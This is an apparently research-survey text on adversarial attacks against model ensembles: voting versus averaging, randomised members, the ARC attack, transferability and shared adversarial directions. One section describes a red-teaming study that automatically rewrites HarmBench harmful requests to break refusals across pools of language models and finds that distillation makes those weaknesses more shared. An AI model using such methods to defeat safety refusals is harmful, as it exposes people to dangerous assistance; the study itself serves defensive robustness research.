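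With more than two classes, the wrong answers have to match here too. Suppose an attack fools three of five members, which answer deer, cat and truck, while the other two still give the correct answer, frog. If the class with the most votes wins, the ensemble is still right. If the rule requires an outright majority, as in Jonas and Evans's version, the ensemble gives no answer. Under the first rule, the attacker needs three members to give the same wrong answer, or four members to be wrong, with at least two of them agreeing.

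*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that an ensemble's vote stays correct if the same strict majority of members answers correctly under every perturbation within the budget. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the majority can consist of different members for different perturbations.

Jonas and Evans's five-member ensembles show how much the voting rule matters. In one ensemble, each network was trained to be robust on two of the ten digits. One of these networks could be certified on only 16.7% of test images, meaning that a proof ruled out any successful perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Under unanimous voting, an attack fails if even one member can't be fooled, and the five together were certified on 84.1% of images, compared with 72.7% for a single network trained to be robust on every digit. Under majority voting,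 checking the members one by one certified almost no images, as one would expect, since only one of the five was trained to be robust on any given digit.

Attacking a vote is also difficult because votes change in jumps, which leaves no gradient to follow. Earlier researchers got around this by attacking the sum of the members' scores. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, tested that method on three CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. Each network had been adversarially trained with a different loss, either the standard one or one of two variants, TRADES and MART. Attacking the summed scores left the vote with 65.2% robust accuracy. A better attack, which at each small step targeted the least confident of the members that were still right, reduced this to 57.3%. Attacking the summed scores had therefore overstated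 the vote's robustness by about eight percentage points.

### Averaged scores

When an ensemble averages its members' scores, the attacker only has to push the mean margin below zero. A perturbation that overcomes every member's margin against the same wrong class also overcomes the mean margin, so fooling the average never takes a larger perturbation than making all the members choose that class. Jonas and Evans prove that if no perturbation within the budget fools the average, none can make all the members agree on a wrong class. However, the average can sometimes be fooled even when no perturbation within the budget makes all the members agree on a wrong class.

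Suppose two members have orthogonal gradients. Member A has a margin of 10 and a gradient of length 10, so its boundary is at distance 1. Member B has a margin of 3 and a gradient of length 1, so its boundary is at distance 3. Fooling both takes a step of √(1² + 3²), or 3.16. The mean margin is 6.5 and the mean gradient has length √(10² + 1²)/2, or 5.02, so a step of 6.5/5.02, or 1.29, is enough to fool the averaged ensemble. At that point A's margin is −2.87 and B's is +2.87. B is still right and has lost almost none of its margin, but A's margin has fallen fast enough to cancel it.

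Fooling A alone takes a step of 1, so adding B lengthens the required step by only 29%, even though B is three times as far from its boundary as A is and its gradient is orthogonal to A's.

Averaging and unanimity require the same step only if moving along the mean gradient brings every margin to zero at the same moment. Two members with equal margins and equally long gradients meet this condition, and so do larger ensembles if every pair of gradients also makes the same angle. The cost formula covers this case. Unequal members meet the condition only by coincidence. If their gradients are orthogonal, for example, each member's margin must be proportional to the squared length of its gradient.

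Devvrit and colleagues had an overconfident member in their ensemble of three networks. They summed the networks' scores and attacked the sum with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Robust accuracy was 51.9%, below the 54.9% of the best network on its own. On the altered images, the TRADES network was right 65.5% of the time, the MART network 66.8%, and the network with standard adversarial training 48.8%. So on more than one image in eight, the ensemble was wrong although the TRADES network was right. The weakest network dominated the sum, and a majority vote of the same three did better, at 57.3%.

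The comparison probably overstates the vote's robustness a little, because an attack on a vote has no gradient to follow and may miss some adversarial examples. The gap was also smaller when the members were about equally robust. With members drawn from five training methods whose robustness was within 0.7 points of each other, the best summed ensemble tested reached 57.9%, and the best vote 59.2%.

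Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that an averaging ensemble can be less robust than its least robust member. Suppose an attacker can push member A into confident error on 30% of images and member B into confident error on a different 30%, and that the fooled member's error always outweighs the other member's correct answer. The average then fails on 60% of images, while each member fails on only 30%. If the pair answered only when both members agreed, it would give no wrong answers on those images, but the attacker could make it refuse to answer on all of them.

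Averaging can also help the defender. Suppose three members each give the correct class, frog, a score of 5, but an attack has raised deer to 6 in the first member, cat to 6 in the second and truck to 6 in the third, with every other score at 0. All three members are wrong, but the average is 5 for frog and 2 for each of the three wrong classes, so the ensemble is right. Under averaging, then, fooling every member is neither necessary nor sufficient to fool the ensemble.

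### Averaging probabilities instead

In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023), Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues distinguish averaging the members' scores from averaging their probabilities. A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1. With two classes, a margin of 0 gives the right class a probability of 0.5, a margin of 3 gives it 0.95, and a margin of 10 gives it 0.99995.

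Averaging probabilities limits the damage one member can do, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a score has no upper limit. Suppose three members have margins of −10, 3 and 3. Their mean is −1.3, so averaging scores gives the wrong answer. The corresponding probabilities of the right class are about 0, 0.95 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.64, so averaging probabilities gives the right answer. Even if an attack reduces one member's probability of the right class to 0, it still has to bring the other two down to an average of 0.75, or margins of about 1.1.

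Averaging probabilities also limits how much a confidently right member can help. With margins of −2, −2 and 5, the mean margin is positive, but the mean probability of the right class is only 0.41. This makes averaging behave more like a vote, and it protects the ensemble better against an attacker who can badly fool a minority of members than against one who can slightly fool a majority.

With two members and two classes, averaging probabilities gives the same prediction as averaging margins, because the mean probability falls below 0.5 exactly when the mean margin falls below zero. In the example with A and B, both therefore fail after the same step of 1.29.

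Jeffares and colleagues studied accuracy rather than attacks, but they found another way an average can hide what its members are doing. When they trained members directly on the ensemble's combined output, some members shifted their predictions in opposite directions. These shifts cancelled in the average, so the members looked diverse without having learned anything different, and the apparent benefit did not carry over to new data. On ImageNet, five small networks trained together this way were 62.7% accurate, compared with 68.1% for five trained separately.

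### Picking a member at random

When an ensemble picks one member at random for each input, a perturbation guarantees an error only if it fools every member, so the attacker tries to make an error as likely as possible. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) expresses this goal as maximizing the expected error, which for a single image is the probability of picking a member that the perturbation fools. If three members are equally likely, fooling one gives a 1/3 chance of error and fooling two gives 2/3. Fooling one of the three therefore helps the attacker here, though it would not change a majority vote.

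Neither a majority vote nor a random pick of one member is always safer. If the attacker can fool exactly one member of three on every image, the vote is always right and the random pick is wrong a third of the time. If the attacker can make exactly two choose the same wrong class on every image, the vote is always wrong and the random pick is right a third of the time. In a two-class problem, a vote fails only when at least half of the members are wrong, so its error under attack is at most twice that of a uniform random pick. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) makes a randomised classifier deterministic by taking a majority vote over several random draws fixed in advance, and the resulting classifier has a closely related error under attack.

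Randomising among classifiers can lower the best achievable error under attack, though *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that it cannot do so on unaltered inputs. Pinot and colleagues prove that, if the attacker is penalised for altering inputs, mixing any fixed classifier with a second one trained against the best attack on the first gives a lower worst-case error. In their toy example, an attacker can flip the original classifier's output on 8 points. Mixing it equally with a second classifier makes 6 of those attacks work only half the time, but it also opens up 3 new attacks that work half the time. The expected number of successes is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5, compared with 7 after adversarial training.

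They then built such a mixture for CIFAR-10 from one adversarially trained network and a second network trained on adversarial examples crafted against the first. They reported 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to the mixture, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in 2022 that the gain came from a weak attack. The adapted PGD attack follows the gradient of the expected loss. For linear members, that gradient is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, so the attack targets an averaged classifier that is not in the ensemble. Suppose two members have orthogonal gradients of length 1 and margins of 1, and the attack's budget is 1.2. A step of 1.2 along the sum of the gradients moves only 0.85 towards each boundary and fools neither member. A step of the same length along one member's gradient fools that member, so the ensemble is wrong half the time.

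Their attack, ARC, goes through the members in turn, starting with the one the ensemble picks most often. For each member, it adjusts the current perturbation to fool that member too, and keeps the change if the expected accuracy does not rise. They built a mixture like Pinot and colleagues' from small CIFAR-10 networks and measured 61.1% robust accuracy under the adapted PGD attack. Under ARC it was 40.7%, below the 45.7% of the first network on its own, and the best policy was to use the first network every time.

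ARC was also tested on three existing networks trained with DVERGE, a method meant to give them different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on adversarial examples made against the others. Picking one network at random for each input gave 43.4% accuracy under the adapted PGD attack but only 14.9% under ARC, so on average fewer than one in six members classified ARC's examples correctly. As with the joint attacks on linear classifiers, one perturbation could fool most members even though attacks on one member rarely transferred to another.

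Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) worked out exactly when picking one of two members at random beats always using the better one. It does when the share of images on which the attacker can fool each member separately, but not both with the same perturbation, is larger than the difference between the members' error rates under attack. In that case, an equal chance of picking each member is best. Otherwise, the defender should use the better member. For example, if the attacker can fool each member on 50% of images, and 20% of all images are ones where it can fool each member but not both at once, the random pick errs 40% of the time.

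This condition explains why the mixture failed. The attacker could fool the first network on 54.3% of images and the second on all of them, a difference of 45.7 points. Randomising would have helped only if more than 84% of the images on which the attacker could fool the first network had no perturbation that fooled both.

The overlap argument therefore holds in a weaker form when the ensemble picks one member at random. For M members that are equally easy to fool, the expected error can fall to 1/M of a single member's error, but only if no perturbation fools two of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag tried to approach this limit by training each new member on attacks against the ensemble built so far. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, five small networks trained this way had 47.4% robust accuracy under the ARC attack. A single adversarially trained network had 42.0%, and five trained separately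 from different random starting weights had 45.8%, so most of the gain came without any training for diversity. If all five members had been as robust as the single network, the lowest possible error would have been about 12%, but the actual error was about 53%.

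## How much do separately trained models overlap, and can the overlap be removed?

How much an ensemble can gain from diversity depends on how much its members' adversarial subspaces would overlap if nobody tried to make them differ. Tramèr and colleagues first measured this overlap in 2017, on ordinary, separately trained models. Their numbers are old and come mostly from MNIST, but they show the overlap that a diversity method has to reduce.

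### Counting shared directions

Their method starts from the loss gradient at an image. To a first approximation, a step along the gradient raises the loss more than any other step of the same length, and the attacker usually needs only a fraction α of that rise to change the model's answer. The earlier limit of (ε/d)² orthogonal adversarial directions then becomes 1/α². If a tenth of the full rise is enough, there are 100 such directions.

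To reach this limit, the attacker takes k perpendicular axes and rotates them, keeping them perpendicular, until the gradient makes the same angle with each one. Each axis then has a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient, so with 16 axes, a step along any one of them gives a quarter of the rise from an equal step along the gradient. (The paper prints the formula for α upside down; α should be the rise the attacker needs divided by the rise from a full step along the gradient.) Nobody knows in advance how large a rise will change the answer, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values of α for each image, tested the resulting directions on the network itself, and kept the value that gave the most successes.

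They first used two fully connected MNIST networks and allowed steps of ℓ2 length 5. On average, 44.3 orthogonal directions fooled the first network, and 24.9 of them also fooled the second. The most vulnerable images had more than 200. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15.2 and 2.2. On DREBIN, a dataset of Android apps that models classify as malware or harmless, they used a cruder method that flipped up to 10 of an app's 1,000 yes-or-no features. It found an average of 42 separate successful changes per app, of which 22 transferred.

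A budget of 5 is large for MNIST. If a linear model had 44 adversarial directions at that budget, its decision boundary would be 0.75 away from the image. The same model would have 11 adversarial directions at a budget of 2.5 and one at a budget of 1.

The number of shared directions is also a poor guide to how often attacks transfer. Only about two of the convolutional networks' 15 directions transferred on their own, yet 63% of random perturbations from the space spanned by all 15 fooled the second network, nearly as many as the 68% for a plain gradient step. In a linear model, half of all steps in such a space would point away from the boundary, so Tramèr and colleagues probably mixed the directions with positive weights only. A random mix of that kind has a cosine of about 0.8 with the gradient, compared with 0.26 for each single direction, so it transfers nearly as often as a gradient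 step.

Chance can't explain why the two networks share adversarial directions. Two random subspaces of the 784-dimensional MNIST input space meet only at zero unless their dimensions add up to more than 784, and two 44-dimensional subspaces add up to only 88. Increasing the dimension from 15 to 44 therefore doesn't make a chance overlap more likely. The shared directions must come from something both networks learned.

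However, models would share some adversarial directions even without learned overlap. Two linear models with orthogonal gradients and 44 adversarial directions each would share 22 of them. Separately trained ImageNet networks can have nearly orthogonal gradients.

But Tramèr and colleagues chose their directions by looking at only one network. If the other network's gradient had been random, its cosine with a chosen direction would typically have been within 0.04 of zero, and fooling that network would have taken a cosine of about 0.15. Fewer than one direction in 10,000 would have transferred. More than half did, which is good evidence of learned overlap. Removing all of that overlap would stop these transfers, but an attacker who knows both networks could still find directions that fool both, about half as many as fool either one alone.

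### How close the decision boundaries are

Tramèr and colleagues then measured the overlap by the distance between models' decision boundaries. They trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST. From each test image, they moved separately towards an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another class, and a random image that the model put in another class. Along each line, they recorded how far they moved before each model's answer changed. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to either. The main exceptions were adversarial directions computed from the support vector machine, and they attributed these exceptions to how their version handles more than two classes.

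For two ordinary neural networks, on average, the first network's boundary was 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. Moving the input about 20% farther than the first boundary is therefore usually enough to fool both.

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the measurement with a second network that had undergone adversarial training. The average gap rose from 0.32 to 0.63, which still puts the second boundary at 2.27 or less on average, under half the budget. They concluded that adversarial training had barely moved the boundary and had mostly caused gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker. This conclusion applies to adversarial training as it stood in 2017. The CIFAR-10 networks that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained on adversarial examples kept more than 40% accuracy under white-box attacks, which gradient masking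 alone would be unlikely to achieve.

Transfer depends heavily on how far the attacker goes past the first boundary. Tramèr and colleagues also tried a search confined to the region around the image where the network is exactly linear. Only 17% of the perturbations it found transferred, compared with 95% for full-length gradient steps, probably because many of the perturbations from the confined search stopped just past the first boundary. Low transfer can therefore result from perturbations that barely cross the boundary, in which case it is weak evidence about whether the models differ.

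They also found a perturbation that can be computed without a model. For the task of telling 3s from 7s, they averaged all the 3s and all the 7s, then moved each test image a distance of 4 along the difference between the two averages, towards the other digit. People could still read the altered digits.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
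| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

An attacker could compute this step from the data alone, and it works to some degree on four quite different kinds of model. This suggests that some of the overlap comes from the task itself.

### A direction that every linear classifier shares

Linear classifiers that correctly separate the same two-class training set must share at least one adversarial direction. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) prove this in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* using the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training points as far from its boundary as possible. The direction perpendicular to that boundary is adversarial for every other classifier that separates the set, at every training point.

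The proof is short. Write each training point as xᵢ, with a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. The max-margin classifier's weight vector, w*, is a weighted sum of the training points:

w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0

Any other classifier with weights w and offset b that gets every point right satisfies yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) > 0 for each i. Multiplying each inequality by αᵢ and adding them up cancels b and leaves w · w* > 0. So w makes an angle of less than 90° with w*, and an attacker can lower a positive point's score under w by moving it against w*, or raise a negative point's score by moving it along w*.

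Linear two-class members that all fit the same training data therefore cannot meet Adam and Speciel's diversity condition at those points. The condition requires that no step harm every member at once, but a step along w* always does. Three such members also cannot have gradients that point 120° apart and cancel completely. Their weight vectors would have to add up to zero, which is impossible because each has a positive dot product with w*. Training for diversity can bring the members' gradients close to cancelling, but linear members cannot reach complete cancellation without losing accuracy on the training set.

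The theorem does not limit the length of the step, however. Charles and colleagues call a direction adversarial if any step along it, however long, changes the answer. They do give a sufficient step length, and in units where w* has length 1 their formula simplifies to

γ* × (the point's distance from the classifier's boundary) / (the nearest training point's distance from that boundary)

where γ* is the max-margin classifier's distance to its own nearest points. For the training point nearest a classifier's boundary, a step just over γ* is enough. For other points the ratio can be huge.

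Suppose the training set has two positive points, (0, 1) and (10, 1), and one negative point, (0, −1). The max-margin boundary is the horizontal axis, so γ* is 1 and the shared direction is straight down. A second classifier, which scores each point as its first coordinate plus 0.01 times its second, also gets all three points right. Fooling it at (10, 1) takes a step of 1,001 straight down, but only about 10 to the left. Charles and colleagues state that one step length along the shared direction fools every such classifier at every training point. This example contradicts that statement, and their proof covers only the point nearest each boundary. An attacker with a fixed limit on perturbation size may therefore gain nothing from the shared direction. Charles and colleagues name adding such a limit as a natural next step.

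Charles and colleagues extend the theorem to classifiers with different training data. Suppose two linear classifiers each learn from n examples drawn independently from the same source, and each confidently classifies all but a fraction ρ of its own examples correctly. With high probability, a single direction is then adversarial for both classifiers on a large part of both training sets. With 60,000 examples each, ρ = 0.05, and scores that never exceed 10, the theorem guarantees that the direction works against both classifiers on at least 45,800 examples from each set. The guarantee weakens as the limit on the scores rises, and disappears once the limit passes about 104. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifiers were trained.

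They also cover a restricted class of neural networks with one hidden layer and only non-negative output weights. For these networks, the inputs given one of the two labels form a convex region. If moving in some direction from one point in a convex region eventually leads out of it, moving in the same direction from any other point in the region does too. The direction from any training example with that label to any example with the other label is therefore adversarial for all such networks that fit the data. The argument works for only one of the two labels, because the other region need not be convex.

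Attacks can transfer from one kind of model to another without transferring back. The direction constructed for these neural networks also works on linear classifiers, but Charles and colleagues give a three-point dataset on which the max-margin direction fails against a network. They saw a similar pattern on MNIST with 50 convolutional networks and 50 support vector machines, each trained on 10,000 random images. Attacks on the networks often fooled other networks and fooled the support vector machines to some extent, but attacks on the support vector machines fooled the networks only slightly more often than random noise did.

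### Features that many models learn

Real image classifiers are not linear, and a different explanation has become popular for them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a useful feature as any function of the input that correlates with the label. A feature is robust if the correlation survives every perturbation within the budget, and non-robust if an attacker can reverse it. People look for features such as ears and tails, but photographs also contain faint patterns that predict the class well and that people don't notice. Training for accuracy doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, so networks learn both.

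To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the altered images look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test images. It got 63.3% right when the wrong classes were random. When each class always received the same wrong label, so that the visible content of the photographs pointed to the wrong answer, it still got 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the ordinary data reached 95.3%.

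The perturbations that fooled the first network therefore contained patterns from which a second network could learn the real classes. Two networks trained on the same kind of photographs will tend to learn the same patterns, and an attack that manipulates those patterns will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five architectures on the relabelled images, which they had made by attacking ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This fits the explanation, though five architectures are a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues also cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer and found that networks could not learn a good classifier from them, so some adversarial examples are just quirks of one model.

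On this account, the overlap is hard to remove because it comes from patterns that make the members accurate, so some members must give up useful information to stop sharing them. DVERGE, a method for training diverse ensembles, builds on this idea by training each member on the non-robust features of the others.

Later work found that non-robust features are less general than they looked. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using supervised learning and three methods that learn without labels. They then measured how much of the accuracy available from natural images each network's internal representation kept. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79% under every method, while those trained on non-robust features kept as little as 31% under the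 worst method. Adversarial examples made against networks trained by one method also hardly transferred to networks trained by another.

Varying the training method might therefore be an easy way to reduce transfer between members. But a joint attack could still be easy when transfer is low.

The 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues also found that ordinary training on images with only robust features gives a fairly robust network. When Li and colleagues tested this with the stronger AutoAttack suite, they measured only limited robustness, and hardly any for networks trained by the other methods. They concluded that features in the data can't be the only source of vulnerability.

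Transfer also depends on the model used to build the attack. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), robust features are more universal than non-robust ones, so attacks built on a robust network should transfer better. Its experiments confirmed this for targets with several architectures, but transfer fell again once the source network's robustness passed a certain point. A low transfer rate from an ordinary substitute network may therefore understate the overlap.

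### Overlap from squeezing many features into few dimensions

A more recent explanation is based on superposition, the term for a network representing more features than a layer has dimensions, as networks often do. The features' directions then cannot all be orthogonal, so changing one feature partly changes others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies this in small artificial networks. In the task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this information through a narrow layer, for example seven classes through two dimensions.

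An attack can then slightly change the evidence for many unrelated classes, and each change moves the network a little towards the wrong answer. The attacks PGD found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction the geometry predicted. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Stevinson and colleagues then varied how evidence for different classes appeared together in the training data, and compared networks that differed only in their random seeds. When evidence for each class appeared independently, the networks arranged the classes differently from one another and only 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence for each class always appeared with evidence for a partner class, 33% transferred. When the classes had a fixed circular order and neighbours tended to appear together, the networks all learned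 nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

Real photographs seem closer to the last case. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on four image datasets and compared the angles between the classes' directions across random seeds. The patterns of angles from different seeds had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, with similar classes such as cats and dogs close together. That would explain why Goodfellow and colleagues' twelve MNIST networks, which differed only in their seeds, had nearly the same weaknesses. Changing only the random seed therefore probably adds little diversity to an ensemble.

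Superposition is probably one cause among several. Stevinson and colleagues show that it is enough to create adversarial examples in their setting, but they do not argue that it is necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in toy models, changing either robustness or the amount of superposition changes the other. In ResNet18, a real image network, the experiments could show only that changing robustness changes the amount of superposition, because no method yet exists for controlling superposition there.

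### A case with almost no transfer

If overlap comes from what models learn, models that learn different things need not overlap. For example, Tramèr and colleagues modified MNIST so that a linear and a quadratic model had different weaknesses. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, both models were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then marked the two central pixels of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

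Neither pixel alone identifies the digit, so a linear model can't use the marker. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly. After retraining, an attacker could fool the linear model with ordinary gradient steps and the quadratic model by tampering with the signs of the two pixels, but neither attack worked on the other model.

This shows that two accurate but fragile models need not share their weaknesses. The result depends on a marker added by hand, however, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset has a similar property.

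### Counting attacks on a pool of models

In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured overlap in groups of 6 to 20 models by counting the distinct attacks needed to break a chosen share of each group. They call this measure Systemic Adversarial Robustness.

Their MNIST experiment used three pools of 20 classifiers. The low-diversity pool had 20 copies of a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, trained on the same data in the same order from different random starting weights. The medium-diversity pool kept the architecture but varied the training sample, distorted the images at random and changed the training settings. The high-diversity pool also varied the architecture, with 16 convolutional networks and 4 networks with one hidden layer. It clearly led both other pools at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and kept an advantage at larger budgets. Varying only the data and training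 settings helped much less.

All these numbers are estimates from the researchers' greedy search. Even with a perfect joint attack, the search could at worst return an estimate nearly four times the true minimum for breaking 17 of 20 models. Real joint attacks also miss inputs that would work, and that error has no general bound.

### Overlap between language models

The same paper applies the measure to large language models. Here an attack is a harmful request rewritten so that a model helps instead of refusing. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used an automated search to add text to each one, aiming to break all the models that were still refusing. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

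The researchers tested whether distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, makes the weaknesses of models in a pool more alike. Distillation is a common way to build cheaper models, and many developers draw on the same few sources. The researchers measured pools of existing models, fine-tuned every model on reasoning text from the open model DeepSeek-R1, and measured again. They then fine-tuned the models further on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though the paper's appendix names Opus 4.5 for some models. The table gives the average number of distinct attacks needed to break every model in a pool.

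| Pool | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

In the pool of eight, the first round of distillation cut the number of attacks needed by a quarter and the second by another 6%. In the pool of six, the second round caused most of the drop. Before distillation, breaking half of the eight models took about 2.0 attacks, so the pool was not very diverse even at the start. After both rounds, it took about 1.4.

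Greater overlap is probably only part of the explanation, because fine-tuning can also weaken each model's tendency to refuse. That lowers the count in two ways. A model that complies with the unaltered request counts as broken without any attack. And if the search leaves any model unbroken, the request receives the maximum score, which is eight attacks for a pool of eight. The average can therefore fall sharply when a single hard-to-break model becomes easier to break, even if the other models' weaknesses are no more alike than before.

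The researchers compared the two effects in a third pool, of ten small models distilled on DeepSeek-R1. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of that pool fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. The number of attacks also started to fall earlier in training. This supports their view that distillation creates shared weaknesses, as it did in their experiment with MNIST classifiers and a common teacher, but it does not show how much of the fall in the larger pools has the same cause. The other types of attack they tried showed the same downward trend.

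Nobody combines the outputs of the models in these pools, so the pools are not ensembles. But an ensemble of several companies' language models would draw on a similar pool, and its members could still share weaknesses.

### Ordinary errors and adversarial errors

Language models also make the same mistakes when nobody attacks them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

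Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between models with the same underlying architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after accounting for those factors. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

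Some of this agreement may have little to do with how the models work internally, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and sometimes the official answer is wrong. Shared mistakes still weaken a majority vote on ordinary questions.

Adversarial errors differ from ordinary ones because an attacker searches for them. If two models each get 10% of ordinary questions wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of questions, which makes the pair look diverse. But an attacker who can reword the questions may find a version of nearly every one that fools both models.

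Two models can also make the same mistakes without sharing adversarial weaknesses. For example, both may repeat a false fact they learned from the same website, while an attack on one leaves the other unaffected. Kim and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to doubt that a collection of accurate models is diverse, but measuring the models' shared adversarial weaknesses requires a joint attack like the one Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran.

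## Does the angle between gradients measure the overlap?

Training members to share fewer weaknesses requires a measure of overlap that is quick to compute and that training can reduce step by step. Kariyappa and Qureshi rejected the existing measures of adversarial subspaces, including Tramèr and colleagues' count of orthogonal directions, because they take a lot of computation or are not differentiable. They used the angle between the members' loss gradients instead, and many later methods do the same. The angle measures overlap well for linear members, but real networks differ from linear models in several ways.

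### Average cosine and coherence

An ensemble of five members has ten pairs of gradients, so a method has to combine ten cosines into one number. Some methods use the average cosine. Kariyappa and Qureshi use coherence, the largest cosine between any two members. Their training penalty, the gradient alignment loss, is a smooth approximation of coherence.

Coherence, the largest cosine between any two members' gradients, can rank ensembles differently from the step needed to fool every member. Suppose two ensembles each have five linear members, all with margins of 1 and gradients of length 1. In one, two members are near-copies with a cosine of 0.95, and every other pair is orthogonal. In the other, every pair has a cosine of 0.095. The average cosine is 0.095 in both, but coherence is ten times higher in the ensemble with the near-copies. Yet fooling all five of its members takes a longer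 step, 2.01 compared with 1.90, because the near-copies count as about one member and each of the other three is orthogonal to all the rest.

If the ensembles average their scores, attacking either one takes a step of 1.90. The step depends on the length of the average gradient, and the cosines affect that length only through their mean. So for linear members with equally long gradients and a given average margin, the average cosine and the number of members determine the exact ℓ2 length of the smallest step that fools the average.

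### Nearly orthogonal gradients and shared boundaries

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to orthogonal. In n dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√n in magnitude, or 0.018 for the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Two unrelated gradients would therefore have a cosine near zero, and even a cosine of 0.1 is more than five times the typical magnitude for random directions.

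Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, compared five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. On 100 images that all five classified correctly, the cosine between two networks' gradients averaged 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the pair. These networks take about 150,000 input values, so random directions would typically give a cosine of about 0.003 in size for a single image, and an average over 100 images would be even closer to zero. The gradients are more aligned than chance would explain, but so weakly that the overlap argument would predict hardly any transfer.

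The attacks transferred well between networks. Liu and colleagues moved each image along one network's gradient until the root-mean-square change was about 23 brightness levels out of 255. The other networks then classified only 7% to 25% of the images correctly, compared with 67% to 86% after random noise of the same size.

The length of the step explains part of this. Between linear members with equal margins, an attack on one has to be 1/c times as long to fool the other too, which is 25 to 100 times at these cosines. The large steps were 15 to 20 times as long as the small ones Liu and colleagues used to fool a single network they had full access to. With those small steps, the other networks still got 84% to 100% of the images right. The small steps were probably longer than necessary, so the true ratio may be higher, and this linear calculation may account for a good share of the transfer.

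The shape of the boundaries probably explains much of the rest. Liu and colleagues mapped each network's answers on a plane through one photograph, of an anemone fish, that contained VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The five networks' boundaries nearly coincided. Even moving against VGG-16's gradient, which should make the right answer more likely, reached a boundary much sooner than moving in the random direction. They attribute this to the gradient changing direction as the image changes. VGG-16's map also had a small hole of wrong answers near the photograph that the other networks lacked, and an attack that stops in it will not transfer. This evidence comes from only one photograph, but it fits the difference between the small and the large steps.

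Two members can have nearly the same boundary even when their gradients are nearly orthogonal. Suppose, as a made-up example, that members A and B both have a margin of 1, which falls by 1 for each unit the attacker moves in one shared direction. Each margin also has a small sine wave along its own orthogonal direction, with a slope of 5 at the photograph but a height of only 0.005. Each gradient then has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 5, so the cosine between the gradients is 1/26, or about 0.04. The two margins never differ by more than 0.01, so the boundaries are practically the same. A step along A's gradient fools both members if it is about five times as long as the shortest step that fools both.

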